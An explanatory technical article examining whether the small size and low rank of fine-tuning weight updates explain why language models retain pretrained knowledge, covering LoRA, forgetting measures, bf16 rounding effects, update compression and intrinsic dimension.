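# Do small and low-rank weight updates explain why fine-tuned models keep their old knowledge?

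## What does fine-tuning change, and what would it mean for old knowledge to survive?

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a text. What it has learned is stored in its weights, several billion numbers arranged in a few hundred rectangular grids, or matrices. Developers train it in stages, starting with pretraining, by far the longest, which uses a huge body of general text and teaches the model grammar, facts and a good deal of skill. Fine-tuning is any further training that starts from the pretrained weights, usually on much less data, to make the model better at particular tasks, such as answering questions or writing Python.

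Write W₀ for one weight matrix before fine-tuning and W for the same matrix afterwards. Then

W = W₀ + Δ

where Δ, the update, is everything that fine-tuning did to that matrix. As algebra this is trivial. It is useful because Δ is itself a matrix, so one can ask how big it is, in how many directions it acts, and how it lines up with W₀.

Those questions matter because fine-tuning data usually contains none of the old material, and ordinary training doesn't reward the model for keeping what it knew. In 1989 the psychologists McCloskey and Cohen showed how much a small network can forget when it learns tasks in sequence. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) recounts that their network learned 17 addition facts involving the number one, then started on the twos. Within one to five rounds its score on the ones fell from 100% to 20%, and by the fifteenth it got none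 right. Large pretrained models have the same kind of shared weights and learn by the same kind of rule, yet they usually lose far less. *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks* (French) reports an early hint of this, Hetherington's finding that relevant prior training could nearly eliminate the interference. *An Empirical Investigation of the Role of Pre-training in Lifelong Learning* (2021) found that modern pretrained networks also forget significantly less than randomly initialised ones. A popular explanation is that Δ is too small, and acts in too few directions, to erase much.

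### Ways of producing an update

Full fine-tuning can change every weight. At each step, the optimiser uses a gradient to find which direction to move each weight to reduce the error on the current batch of text, then moves the weights slightly that way. The total change, Δ, is the sum of these steps. The method takes a lot of storage because each new task produces another complete set of weights.

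Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper way. Low-rank adaptation freezes W₀ and trains only an added product of two thin matrices:

W = W₀ + (α/r) · BA

If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B is d × r and A is r × k, where r is much smaller than d and k. The constant α scales their product. A starts with random entries and B with zeros, so the product is zero and training begins at exactly the pretrained model. The first step can change only B, because the gradient for A is proportional to B, which is still zero. In effect, B receives only the part of the full matrix's gradient that lies along the r random directions in A, which is why *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the adapter as a gradient compressor. After training, one can add the scaled product to W₀ and run the model at its original speed.

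Hu and colleagues hypothesized that adapting a model requires only a low-rank change to its weights, drawing on earlier work on how few dimensions a fine-tuning task requires. On GPT-3, they found that a rank of 1 or 2 could be enough for matrices of full rank 12,288. Their hypothesis was about learning the new task. The idea that training fewer parameters also keeps a model close to the original is a separate hypothesis, which *LoRA Learns Less and Forgets Less* (Biderman, Portes and colleagues, 2024) credits to other work and tests.

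Llama-2-7B, an open model from Meta, can be used to calculate the saving. A configuration file on Hugging Face lists 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and an inner feed-forward width of 11,008. Each layer has four attention projections, which move information between positions in the text, and three feed-forward projections, which process each position separately. An adapter of rank 16 needs 16 × (d + k) numbers for each d × k matrix.

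| Matrices | Shape of each | Pretrained weights | LoRA parameters, r = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 attention projections | 4,096 × 4,096 | 67,108,864 | 524,288 |
| 3 feed-forward projections | 4,096 × 11,008 | 135,266,304 | 724,992 |
| One layer | | 202,375,168 | 1,249,280 |
| All 32 layers | | 6,476,005,376 | 39,976,960 |

That makes about 40 million trainable numbers, or 0.6% of the model's 6.74 billion weights. The 6.74 billion includes the token embeddings, which have no adapter here.

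Despite the 0.6% figure, LoRA changes essentially every weight in the matrices it is applied to. One attention adapter has 131,072 numbers, but the product of its two matrices has 16.8 million entries, and generally nearly all of them are non-zero. The formula also doesn't limit the size of the change. It guarantees only that Δ has rank at most r.

The training data varies as much as the method does. Instruction fine-tuning uses pairs of prompts and good responses, and the model learns to produce the response. Continued pretraining returns to next-token prediction on raw text from a new domain. Biderman and colleagues ran both on Llama-2-7B. Their instruction sets contained 73 million tokens of programming questions and 103 million of mathematics, while their continued pretraining used 20 billion tokens of Python code or mathematical web pages. Because continued pretraining used roughly two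 hundred times as much data, a finding about updates from one regime may well not hold in the other.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses instead of copying supplied ones. A grader scores them, and the update makes high-scoring responses more probable. The grader might be a test suite for code or a second network trained on human preferences. Many recipes also penalise the KL divergence from the starting model, a measure of how far the output probabilities have moved.

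### Size and rank, on a matrix small enough to check

A matrix takes in a vector and returns another. Singular value decomposition splits that action into separate channels. Each channel has an input direction, an output direction and a singular value, the factor by which it stretches whatever arrives along the input direction. The input directions are all at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions. Take

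```
      3  1  0
M  =  1  3  0
      0  0  1
```

The input (1, 1, 0) comes out as (4, 4, 0), four times as long. The input (1, −1, 0) comes out as (2, −2, 0), twice as long, and (0, 0, 1) comes out unchanged. These inputs are at right angles, so they are the channels, and the singular values are 4, 2 and 1. (Input and output directions coincide here only because of M's symmetry. Usually they differ.) M is then the sum of one simple matrix per channel:

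```
      2  2  0       1 -1  0       0  0  0
M  =  2  2  0   +  -1  1  0   +   0  0  0
      0  0  0       0  0  0       0  0  1
```

The Frobenius norm measures a matrix's overall size and is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. For M it is √21, about 4.58. The squared singular values have the same sum, 16 + 4 + 1 = 21. The spectral norm is the most that M can stretch any unit input, which is its largest singular value, 4. We judge whether an update is small by its relative displacement, which is its norm divided by the norm of the original weights. If M were the update to a matrix with Frobenius norm 458, the relative displacement would be 1%.

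The rank is the number of channels with a non-zero singular value, so M has rank 3. The energy rank is the number of channels needed to hold 90% of the squared Frobenius norm. M's top channel holds 16/21, or 76%, and the top two hold 95%, so its energy rank is 2. The stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the squared largest singular value, which for M is 21/16, or about 1.3. It need not be a whole number, and it falls towards 1 as the top channel's share grows.

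The difference between 3, 2 and 1.3 hardly matters on a 3 × 3 matrix, but the same three counts can differ widely on a matrix of realistic size. A 4,096 × 4,096 update with one singular value of 10 and the other 4,095 equal to 0.1 has a rank of 4,096, an energy rank of 2,687 and a stable rank of 1.4. One researcher could report that this update is full-rank and another that it is very nearly rank one, and both would be correct. Much of the apparent conflict in this literature comes from using different counts, so a claim that an update "is low-rank" means little unless the reader knows which count was used.

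Similarly, whether an update counts as small depends on the norm used to measure it. Suppose two updates to such a matrix both have Frobenius norm 1. If one is concentrated in a single channel and the other is spread evenly over all 4,096, their spectral norms are 1 and 1/64. The concentrated update can therefore disturb an input aligned with its channel 64 times as much as the other update can.

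### Three things that go by the name of forgetting

The most common measure of forgetting is a drop in benchmark scores. Biderman and colleagues train on code or mathematics and then average the model's accuracy on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and ARC-Challenge, which are multiple-choice tests of common sense and school science. These tests are easy to run and measure something users care about. But a lower score doesn't distinguish between a model that has lost the knowledge and one that still has it but fails to use it when a question is asked in a particular format.

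Another approach measures the loss on pretraining text, which is roughly how badly the model predicts each next token on average. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) converts the rise in loss into lost pretraining. A score of 90% means the fine-tuned model predicts that text only as well as if it had pretrained on 10% fewer tokens. *Scaling Laws for Forgetting during Finetuning with Pretraining Data Injection* (2025) found that, on this scale, small models could lose up to 80% of the progress they had made in pretraining. Loss tests far more of what a model has learned than three benchmarks do, but it is an average over all the text, so forgetting a few hundred facts would barely change it. Loss can also rise when no facts have been forgotten. For example, a model that has just learned to write chat replies will predict ordinary web pages less well.

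In the most demanding sense, knowledge is lost only if nobody can get it back with reasonable effort. Psychologists have long tested for this with the method of savings, which measures how long relearning takes. French's 1999 review describes how Hetherington and Seidenberg applied it to networks that seemed to have forgotten everything. They found that many relearned the old material very quickly, although later work found deeper forgetting. Knowledge is *recoverable* if it returns when the update is partly undone, or after far less retraining than it took to learn, and *overwritten* if relearning it takes about as much training as learning it from scratch.

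Savings is an imperfect measure of surviving knowledge, since a network might relearn quickly just because it is good at learning that sort of thing. *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models* (Zheng, Cai and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by testing the model on facts left out of the retraining. The researchers pretrained a model on the biographies of 100,000 invented people, taught it to answer questions about them, and then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 steps of this last stage, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to around 10%. They then retrained each checkpoint for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. This retraining can restore the habit of answering, but it cannot supply a birthday that is not in the data. After retraining, the checkpoint from the end of training on the new people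 got 96% of the held-out questions right, so by this test the model had lost very little of its old knowledge.

So a single accuracy figure cannot distinguish hidden knowledge from erased knowledge. Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) show this in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, where recall of old facts collapsed and then partly came back while training continued on new facts alone. Knowledge that survives the first drop can still be lost later. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained models on an artificial grammar and then fine-tuned them on text that never used some of its rules. The models soon stopped using those rules, but their internal representations of the rules stayed intact for orders of magnitude more steps before starting to decay. All of these results come from small models trained on synthetic data,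 which makes such clean measurements possible but is also a reason for some caution about the numbers.

### The explanation as a chain of claims

People often state the explanation in one breath, as "fine-tuning is a small, low-rank change, so it doesn't erase much." It is really four claims:

1. The update is small: the norm of Δ is a small fraction of the norm of W₀.
2. The update uses few directions: its rank, by some stated count, is far below the dimensions of the matrix.
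3. Therefore the update misses what W₀ stores.
4. Therefore the old knowledge remains recoverable.

Measurement can test whether an update is small and whether it is low-rank, and either can be true without the other. Adding slight random noise to every weight is a small update of full rank, while a rank-16 LoRA adapter trained with a high learning rate can be a large update.

The argument depends mostly on the step to "misses what is stored", which is an inference. The matrix M shows how it can fail. Suppose M now represents pretrained weights, and we subtract a rank-one update of norm 1. Along the direction (1, 1, 0), the update cuts the top singular value from 4 to 3, so M still responds to that input, but more weakly. An update of the same size and rank along (0, 0, 1) cuts the singular value from 1 to 0, which erases whatever M did with that input. Real networks have many layers with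 nonlinear steps between them, which makes the effect of a small change harder to predict. French's review describes "weight cliffs", places where moving the weights a short distance wrecks earlier learning.

Old knowledge can also be recoverable without surviving in the other senses, or survive in those senses without being recoverable. An update might directly change the stored associations and still take little retraining to reverse. It might also preserve the associations in each matrix but cause small disturbances that accumulate across layers until brief retraining can't restore the answers.

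Even if old knowledge survives fine-tuning, the small size or low rank of the update may not be the reason. *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models* (2024) collects other proposed explanations from earlier work. One is that pretraining leaves the weights in a flat region of the loss landscape, where moving them does little harm. Another is that larger models' internal representations overlap less, so new learning interferes less with old. Marek and colleagues point to spare capacity, the room a model has left for new information after pretraining. If any of these explanations is right, a model might keep most of its knowledge through a fairly large update of any rank.

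## How far does fine-tuning move the weights?

The claim that the update is small is the easiest part of the explanation to check. In an early test, *How fine can fine-tuning be?*, Radiya-Dixit and Wang (2020) fine-tuned BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. They trained a version with 109 million weights on eight language tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. The runs ranged from 234 to 36,816 optimiser steps. Radiya-Dixit and Wang then measured how far the attention matrices had moved and compared this with the distance between two random initialisations of a matrix of the same size.

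The L1 distance, which is based on the absolute differences between entries, was 0.1 to 3.3 between the fine-tuned and pretrained matrices and 16.7 to 20.0 between two random matrices. The angular distance was 0.001 to 0.027 for the fine-tuned matrices and 0.5 for the random ones. An angular distance of 0.5 is a right angle, so the longest run turned the matrices by about 5 degrees. If their norms stayed the same, the matrices moved by about 8% of their norm in the longest run and about 0.3% in the shortest.

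Being closer than a random matrix is a weak test, though, and another experiment by Radiya-Dixit and Wang also suggests not reading too much into closeness. They taught BERT the tasks by training only a small output layer and a mask that set some pretrained weights to zero and left the rest unchanged. Zeroing anywhere from 1% to 40% of the weights reduced accuracy only slightly, and most of these solutions were far from the original in L1 distance. A task can therefore have good solutions far from the pretrained weights, even though ordinary fine-tuning finds one nearby.

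### Displacement by training stage

In *What a Weight Update Buys*, Shiromani (2026) measured the relative displacement from each training stage in modern released models. Many of the figures come from Olmo 3, a model with 7 billion weights. Its developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the checkpoint from each stage. The models' preference training uses direct preference optimisation (DPO), which takes pairs of responses and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one.

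| Stage | Released models | Relative displacement |
|---|---|---|
| Two stretches at the end of pretraining | Olmo 3 | 0.37–0.38 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Olmo 3 | 0.15–0.16 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, or a whole instruct recipe | Qwen2.5, Tülu 3, OLMo 2 and others | about 0.01–0.16 |
| Preference training (DPO) | Olmo 3, Tülu 3, Zephyr | 0.0004–0.0014 |
| Reinforcement learning | Olmo 3, Tülu 3 | 0.0006–0.0015 |

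Olmo 3's update is at the high end for supervised fine-tuning, which moved Tülu 3 by 0.026 and OLMo 2 7B by 0.039. Reinforcement learning updates vary less, from 0.0003 for OLMo 2 7B to 0.0032 for ProRL, which its developers deliberately trained for a long time. The largest of all these "small" updates is about 500 times the smallest.

How far pretraining moves the weights depends on how many steps are measured. Shiromani worked back from the end of Olmo 3's main pretraining stage and found a displacement of 0.027 over 814 steps, 0.16 over about 100,000 and 0.92 over a million. Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning therefore moved the weights about as far as the last 100,000 steps of that stage did, which is hard to call small, at least in distance.

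Another common way to report closeness is the cosine of the angle between the old and new weights, treated as two long vectors. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, found cosines of 0.99 or more for seven pairs of base and instruct models and for the post-training stages of OLMo 2 1B, though only 0.20 to 0.60 for specialist code and mathematics models. A cosine of 0.99 sounds like near-identity. But if the two sets of weights have equal norms, then

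‖W − W₀‖ / ‖W₀‖ = √(2(1 − cos θ))

and a cosine of 0.99 gives √0.02, a displacement of 14%. A displacement of 0.001, typical of preference training, corresponds to a cosine of 0.9999995. Rounded to two decimal places, the cosine hides most of the range in the table. Altaf also measured the seven instruct updates directly and got 1.2% to 12.7% of the size of the weights.

Cosine similarity is better for detecting a wrong choice of base model. Altaf found that the released OLMo 2 1B supervised model has a cosine of 0.00 with the main release of its supposed base model, so the two are unrelated. Its actual base appears to be a checkpoint on a separate branch, with which it has a cosine of 0.995. Subtracting the main release from the supervised model would therefore measure the distance between two different pretraining runs.

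Displacements from different papers are only roughly comparable. Altaf reports a displacement of 0.4% for OLMo 2 1B's preference stage, while Shiromani reports 0.085%. Altaf leaves out the token embeddings, which may partly explain the difference.

### Why training stops nearby

Most developers fine-tune with Adam, an optimiser that divides a running average of each weight's gradient by a running estimate of the gradient's usual size. Because of this division, each step moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, whether the gradient is large or tiny, although Shiromani notes that a step can briefly reach about three times that rate.

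We can therefore estimate roughly how far a run can move a weight. Suppose the learning rate is 0.00001, the run lasts 1,000 steps, and weights have a typical size of 0.02, which is a reasonable assumption for models of this kind. If every step pushes a weight the same way, it moves by 1,000 × 0.00001 = 0.01, half its original size. If the steps have random signs, they mostly cancel, and the typical movement is √1,000 × 0.00001, or about 0.0003, which is 1.6% of the original size.

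Shiromani's controlled runs show which case is closer to real training. Shiromani trained Qwen2.5-0.5B, a small open model from Alibaba, for 600 steps at three constant learning rates. The two middle columns below come from the same arithmetic, again assuming weights of 0.02.

| Learning rate | If all steps agree | If signs are random | Measured, supervised | Measured, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
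| 0.0000005 | 0.015 | 0.0006 | 0.0013 | 0.0003 |
| 0.000005 | 0.15 | 0.006 | 0.006 | 0.003 |
| 0.00005 | 1.5 | 0.06 | 0.037 | 0.030 |

All six measurements are within a factor of about two of the random-sign figure and far below the ceiling. Longer runs also fit the random-sign figure better than the ceiling, and this comparison doesn't depend on the assumed weight size. At the middle rate, Shiromani extended training from 600 steps to 10,000, nearly 17 times as many. The displacement grew by a factor of 2.8 for supervised fine-tuning and 3.8 for DPO. Purely random steps would give a factor of about 4.1.

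Even so, the steps can teach the task through a small, consistent drift in a useful direction, which adds little to the total distance. Distance is therefore a poor measure of how much a model learned. Altaf trained Qwen2.5-0.5B with DPO on real preference data, then ran a control on the same pairs with the better and worse responses swapped in a random half of them, which left no overall preference to learn. On held-out pairs, the first model picked the better response 65% of the time and the control 51%, which is chance, but both updates had a Frobenius norm of 1.37.

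In Olmo 3, supervised fine-tuning moved the weights roughly 200 to 400 times as far as preference training. In the controlled runs, which used a much smaller model and the same learning rate and number of steps for both stages, it moved them only 1.2 to 4 times as far. This suggests that most of the gap between stages also comes from the learning rates and training lengths that developers choose. If so, an update is small because the run was short and used a low learning rate, and training for longer or at a higher learning rate on the same data would give a larger update.

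### Rounding and the apparent sparsity of reinforcement learning

An update could also be small in that it changes few weights. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released checkpoints and found that reinforcement learning and preference training left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while supervised fine-tuning left only 6% to 15% unchanged. They suggested that this might be why reinforcement learning preserves earlier abilities better.

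Mukherjee and colleagues attributed the sparsity mainly to the training data. They argued that few weights need to change when a model learns from responses to which it already assigns high probability. Supervised fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers also left about 90% of the weights unchanged, while DPO on unfamiliar data left only about 7% unchanged. Removing the KL penalty made almost no difference to the sparsity.

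But the checkpoints they compared were in bf16, a 16-bit number format with only 8 significant binary digits. Near 0.02, neighbouring bf16 numbers are about 0.00012 apart, so any change smaller than half that gap, 0.00006, is lost to rounding. An Adam step of 0.00001 is about a sixth of that threshold, so it would leave a weight of this size unchanged.

Whether small steps add up depends on the training setup. Some software keeps the weights only in bf16, so rounding erases each small step, and even a thousand steps in the same direction would leave the weight where it started. Other software keeps a second, 32-bit copy of the weights and rounds it only for computation. Small steps accumulate in that copy, and after seven steps in the same direction a weight near 0.02 rounds to the next bf16 number. The saved bf16 checkpoint will still show no change for any weight that has moved less than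 half the gap between neighboring bf16 numbers in total.

Rounding is especially likely to hide updates in reinforcement learning, which uses low learning rates. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, trained models from three families for 400 steps at a typical learning rate of 0.000003. At each step, about 99% of the weights received a non-zero gradient, yet about 99% kept the same bf16 value. For most weights, even a step of ten times the learning rate, their worst-case bound for Adam, would have been too small to change that value. Over 400 steps of 0.000003 with random signs, a weight would move by a net 0.00006 or so. That is almost exactly half the gap between neighboring bf16 values near 0.02, so many weights could look unchanged after training had moved all of them.

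The direct test is to repeat the training at higher precision. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) did this in *RL's Razor*. The resulting models performed identically, but their updates were not sparse. Shiromani later reran OLMo 2 1B's published preference recipe twice with a 32-bit copy of the weights. After rounding to bf16, 47.8% and 47.9% of the weights were unchanged, compared with 47.9% in the released model. In separate runs that kept the weights only in bf16, the share of unchanged weights fell from 99% at the lowest learning rate to between 36% and 46% at the highest. Altaf accidentally hit the same problem in a first round of experiments, where 77% to 98% of the weights never changed, and had to redo the runs at higher precision.

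Rounding is probably only part of the explanation. *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* (Zhang, Mukherjee and Peng, 2026), which shares two authors with the original paper, measures each weight's Fisher information, or how strongly a small change in that weight affects the model's output probabilities. It proves that a weight with low Fisher information must have a small expected gradient when the training signal is limited in size. It also reports training only the weights with the highest Fisher information in a 1.7-billion-weight Qwen model on mathematics. Training 0.1% of the weights gave 85% of the improvement from full training, and training 5% gave 99%. Training the same number of randomly chosen weights gave much worse results.

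Useful learning can therefore fit into a small set of weights, but this still doesn't show that ordinary reinforcement learning leaves the other weights unchanged. The proof concerns the gradient at a single step, and Adam rescales gradients before updating the weights. The exact zeros in the released checkpoints are weak evidence that the old weights didn't change.

Rounding affects the number of weights that change far more than the distance they move. In Shiromani's reruns of the OLMo 2 recipe, the displacement at full precision was within 1% of the released model's, even though almost half of the released update's entries were zero. The displacements in the first table should therefore be fairly accurate where training kept a 32-bit copy of the weights. Where it didn't, steps lost to rounding can make the update much smaller. In the controlled runs at the two lower learning rates, models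 with a 32-bit copy moved 1.5 to 14 times as far as models without one.

### How much of an update is needed?

Two compression methods are often cited as evidence that fine-tuning changes very little. BitDelta, which Liu and colleagues published in 2024, replaces the update with

Δ ≈ a · sign(Δ)

where a is a single number for the whole matrix. Each entry keeps one bit, recording whether the weight went up or down, and every weight in the matrix then moves by the same amount. Altaf describes the loss in performance as small. The approximation is cruder than that makes it sound. If the entries of Δ follow a normal distribution, the best choice of a still leaves an error with 60% of the update's norm.

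DARE, which Yu and colleagues published in the same year, deletes entries at random. It keeps each entry with probability p and multiplies the ones it keeps by 1/p, so the average stays the same. With p = 0.1, ten entries of 0.0001 become, on average, nine zeros and one entry of 0.001. Yu and colleagues found that many fine-tuned models kept their task performance after DARE deleted 90% of the entries, and some after it deleted 99%.

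It is tempting to picture DARE as shrinking the update to a tenth of its size, but the norm actually grows. Multiplying the survivors by 1/p raises the expected squared norm by a factor of 1/p, so keeping 10% of the entries takes the model about 3.2 times as far from its pretrained weights, and keeping 1% takes it 10 times as far. The model can behave almost the same because the errors DARE adds have random signs. Each output of a matrix sums thousands of terms, and random errors largely cancel in that sum, while the entries of a trained update work together. (Shiromani's name for this advantage over a random change of the same size is leverage.)

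The cancellation works less well when DARE drops more entries or the update is larger. Shiromani measured the damage as the shift DARE causes in the model's outputs, as a percentage of the shift caused by the full update, with both shifts measured by KL divergence. For OLMo 2 1B's reinforcement learning update, which has a displacement of 0.0005, the damage was 0.2% with half the entries kept, 2% with a tenth and 22% with a hundredth. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with a displacement of 0.01, the damage was 53% with a tenth kept. DARE failed at that level for several of the larger supervised updates. The advice that one can throw away 90% of an update is therefore often wrong for large updates, though it works for small ones.

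BitDelta and DARE both show that updates are redundant, in that many different changes to the weights produce nearly the same new behaviour. They give much less evidence about forgetting, because they start from intact pretrained weights and test whether a compressed update can reproduce the fine-tuned model, including whatever that model has forgotten. If fine-tuning made a model unable to name the capital of Mongolia, a one-bit version that perfectly reproduced the fine-tuned model would fail on the same question.

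## How few dimensions can a fine-tuning task be learned in?

BitDelta and DARE simplify an update after training has found it. A stricter experiment limits the update before training starts, by letting the weights move only along a few random directions. Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, introduced this method for networks trained from scratch. Put all D weights of a network into one long vector θ. Instead of training θ directly, train a short vector z of d numbers and set

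θ = θ₀ + Pz

where θ₀ is the starting point and P is a random D × d matrix that never changes. Because z starts at zero, training begins at θ₀, and however long it runs, it can only reach points in a d-dimensional slice of the full space. The researchers repeat the training with larger and larger d until the network performs well. The smallest d that works is the task's intrinsic dimension.

Li and colleagues use a toy problem with 1,000 weights to explain why a small d can be enough. It has ten requirements: the first hundred weights must sum to 1, the next hundred to 2, and so on up to 10. From any solution, the weights can change in 990 independent directions and still meet all ten. A random slice of ten dimensions will almost surely hit this set of solutions, while a slice of nine will almost surely miss it. The intrinsic dimension is therefore 10, the same as the number of requirements.

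Real tasks have no such exact boundary, so Li and colleagues count a run as a success if it reaches 90% of the score from ordinary training. When they required 100%, tiny changes in accuracy changed the result a lot. They call the smallest number of dimensions that meets the 90% threshold d90. For a network with 199,210 weights trained to classify handwritten digits, d90 was only about 750. Across 20 such networks, the number of weights varied by a factor of 24, but d90 varied by a factor of only 1.33.

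### Starting from a pretrained model

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, applied the method to fine-tuning by making θ₀ the pretrained weights. Their largest RoBERTa model, a successor to BERT, has 355 million weights, and an ordinary random P with d = 1,000 would have taken 1.42 terabytes to store. They used the Fastfood transform instead, which builds a random projection out of structured matrices that need very little storage. They also tried a variant that scales the change in each layer:

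θᵢ = θ₀,ᵢ + λᵢ(Pz)ᵢ

Here i is the layer's index and λᵢ is its trained scale. With m layers, m of the d trainable numbers are scales and the other d − m make up z. Training can then put more of the change into the layers that matter most for the task.

As before, the target is 90% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning. If a fully fine-tuned model gets 85% of the answers right, the target is 0.9 × 85% = 76.5%. The table gives d90 for two tasks. In MRPC, which has about 3,700 training pairs, the model judges whether two sentences mean the same thing. In QQP, which has about 363,000, it judges whether two questions do.

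| Model | MRPC, layer-scaled | QQP, layer-scaled | MRPC, plain | QQP, plain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 | 1,861 | 9,295 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 | 2,493 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 | 1,000 | 1,389 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 | 322 | 774 |

207 numbers, which fit in less than a kilobyte, are enough to adapt a model with 355 million weights to MRPC. The target is more lenient than it sounds, though, because it is 90% of full fine-tuning's score, not 90% of its improvement. About two-thirds of MRPC pairs mean the same thing, so a model that always answers "yes" gets about 67%. Hu and colleagues list full fine-tuning of RoBERTa-Large at 90.9%, which puts the target near 82%, about 60% of the way from 67% to the full score.

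Aghajanyan and colleagues also pretrained a RoBERTa-Base from scratch and measured d90 on six tasks every 10,000 steps. It fell steadily during pretraining, even though pretraining used none of the tasks' data. Among released models, larger ones also tended to have a lower d90. *How Many Degrees of Freedom Do We Need to Train Deep Networks* suggests one reason, that training needs fewer dimensions when it starts from a lower loss. Aghajanyan and colleagues describe pretraining as learning a compression scheme, so that the more a model already contains, the fewer numbers it takes to specify a new task.

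### Why few dimensions need not mean little forgetting

These experiments tested each model only on the new task, so any conclusion about whether it kept its old knowledge needs further argument.

Even if a task can be learned in a small slice of the weight space, full fine-tuning doesn't restrict the weights to that slice, and Aghajanyan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody had shown in theory that it stays in one. In the toy problem, 990 directions have no effect on the score. If old knowledge depends on some of those directions, a good solution that preserves it may well exist, but nothing in the new task stops training from changing them and damaging it. Cheng, Eslamian and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting When Random Low-Dimensional Reparameterizations Train Neural Networks*, likewise separate whether a slice contains a good solution from whether the optimiser finds it. *Formalizing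 the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes* (2026) points out that even the measured dimension can depend on choices such as the learning rate.

Restricting training to few dimensions can also make the update larger. In the toy problem, the nearest solution in a random 100-dimensional slice is typically about 3.3 times as far from the start as the nearest solution overall, because a random slice rarely contains the shortest path to a solution. The distance grows further as the slice shrinks toward the minimum of ten dimensions. Hu and colleagues' measurements of one attention matrix in GPT-3 show a similar pattern. The rank-4 update had a Frobenius norm of 6.91, or 11% of the pretrained matrix's norm, while the rank-64 update had a norm of 3.57, or 6%. This is only one matrix, though, and LoRA's scaling constant may account for some of the difference.

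A low dimension also doesn't limit how much an update can damage the model's old knowledge. For example, adding the update −tθ₀ to the original weights θ₀ involves only one trainable number, t, but increasing t from 0 to 1 shrinks every weight to zero.

Intrinsic dimension also differs from matrix rank. Suppose d = 1, so that training can only choose how far to move along one random direction in weight space. The part of that direction belonging to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix is a matrix of 16.8 million random numbers. Its rank is 4,096, its energy rank is about 2,090 and its stable rank is about 1,020. An update with one degree of freedom is therefore high-rank by every measure used here. Conversely, a rank-1 LoRA adapter on the same matrix has 8,192 trainable numbers, about 40 times as many as RoBERTa-Large needed for MRPC in the entire network. Some later methods exploit this difference. *RandLoRA*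 (2025), for example, makes full-rank updates with few trainable parameters.

### From intrinsic dimension to LoRA

Hu and colleagues took their low-rank hypothesis from these two papers, reasoning that if a model can learn a task in a small random subspace, the update to each matrix might have a low rank too. This is an analogy and doesn't follow from the earlier results, because dimension and rank are different, so the hypothesis needed its own test.

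They tested this on GPT-3. With adapters on the query and value projections (two of the four attention matrices), rank 1 scored 73.4% on turning questions into database queries and rank 64 scored 73.5%. The scores for judging whether one sentence follows from another were 91.3% and 91.4%. They also compared the directions learned at ranks 8 and 64. Only the top direction overlapped substantially between the two runs, so they suspected that the extra directions mostly held noise.

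This is good evidence that a low-rank update can be enough for such tasks. It is weak evidence about the rank of the update that full fine-tuning finds, because LoRA can't produce a high-rank one. Hu and colleagues didn't expect a small rank to work for every task. In a footnote, they write that if a task were in a different language from the pretraining text, retraining the whole model could certainly do better than a small-rank update.

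### Reasoning with 13 parameters

Judging whether two sentences match is an easy task for a language model. The most surprising recent results come from harder ones. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, introduced TinyLoRA, which changes each matrix by

W = W₀ + UΣ(v₁P₁ + … + vᵤPᵤ)Vᵀ

U, Σ and V hold the two strongest channels of W₀, and each Pᵢ is a fixed random 2 × 2 matrix that mixes those channels. Training adjusts only the coefficients v, and many weight matrices can share them. If all the weight matrices share one coefficient, the whole model has a single trainable parameter.

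Morris and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school math problems. They used GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several sampled answers to each question. Accuracy rose from 76% to 91% with 13 trained parameters and to 95% with 120. Supervised training on written solutions reached only 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120.

Some of the 15-point gain was probably not mathematics. In a second set of experiments, with a different setup, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before any training, and full training reached 91.7%. By the 90% rule, the intrinsic dimension of GSM8K for this model would then be zero. The average over six benchmarks, most of them harder, is more informative:

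| Trained parameters | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B-Math |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 13 | 50.1 | not reported |
| 196 | 53.2 | 43.7 |
| 392 | 54.4 | 52.8 |
| All 7.6 billion | 55.2 | 59.5 |

The number of parameters needed depends heavily on the starting model. With 196 parameters, the Instruct model made 87% of the improvement it got from full training, while the Math model made 29%. Llama models needed about ten times as many parameters as Qwen models to reach the same performance, and barely improved with fewer than five parameters. Larger Qwen models needed fewer parameters than smaller ones, which fits the earlier trend in d90.

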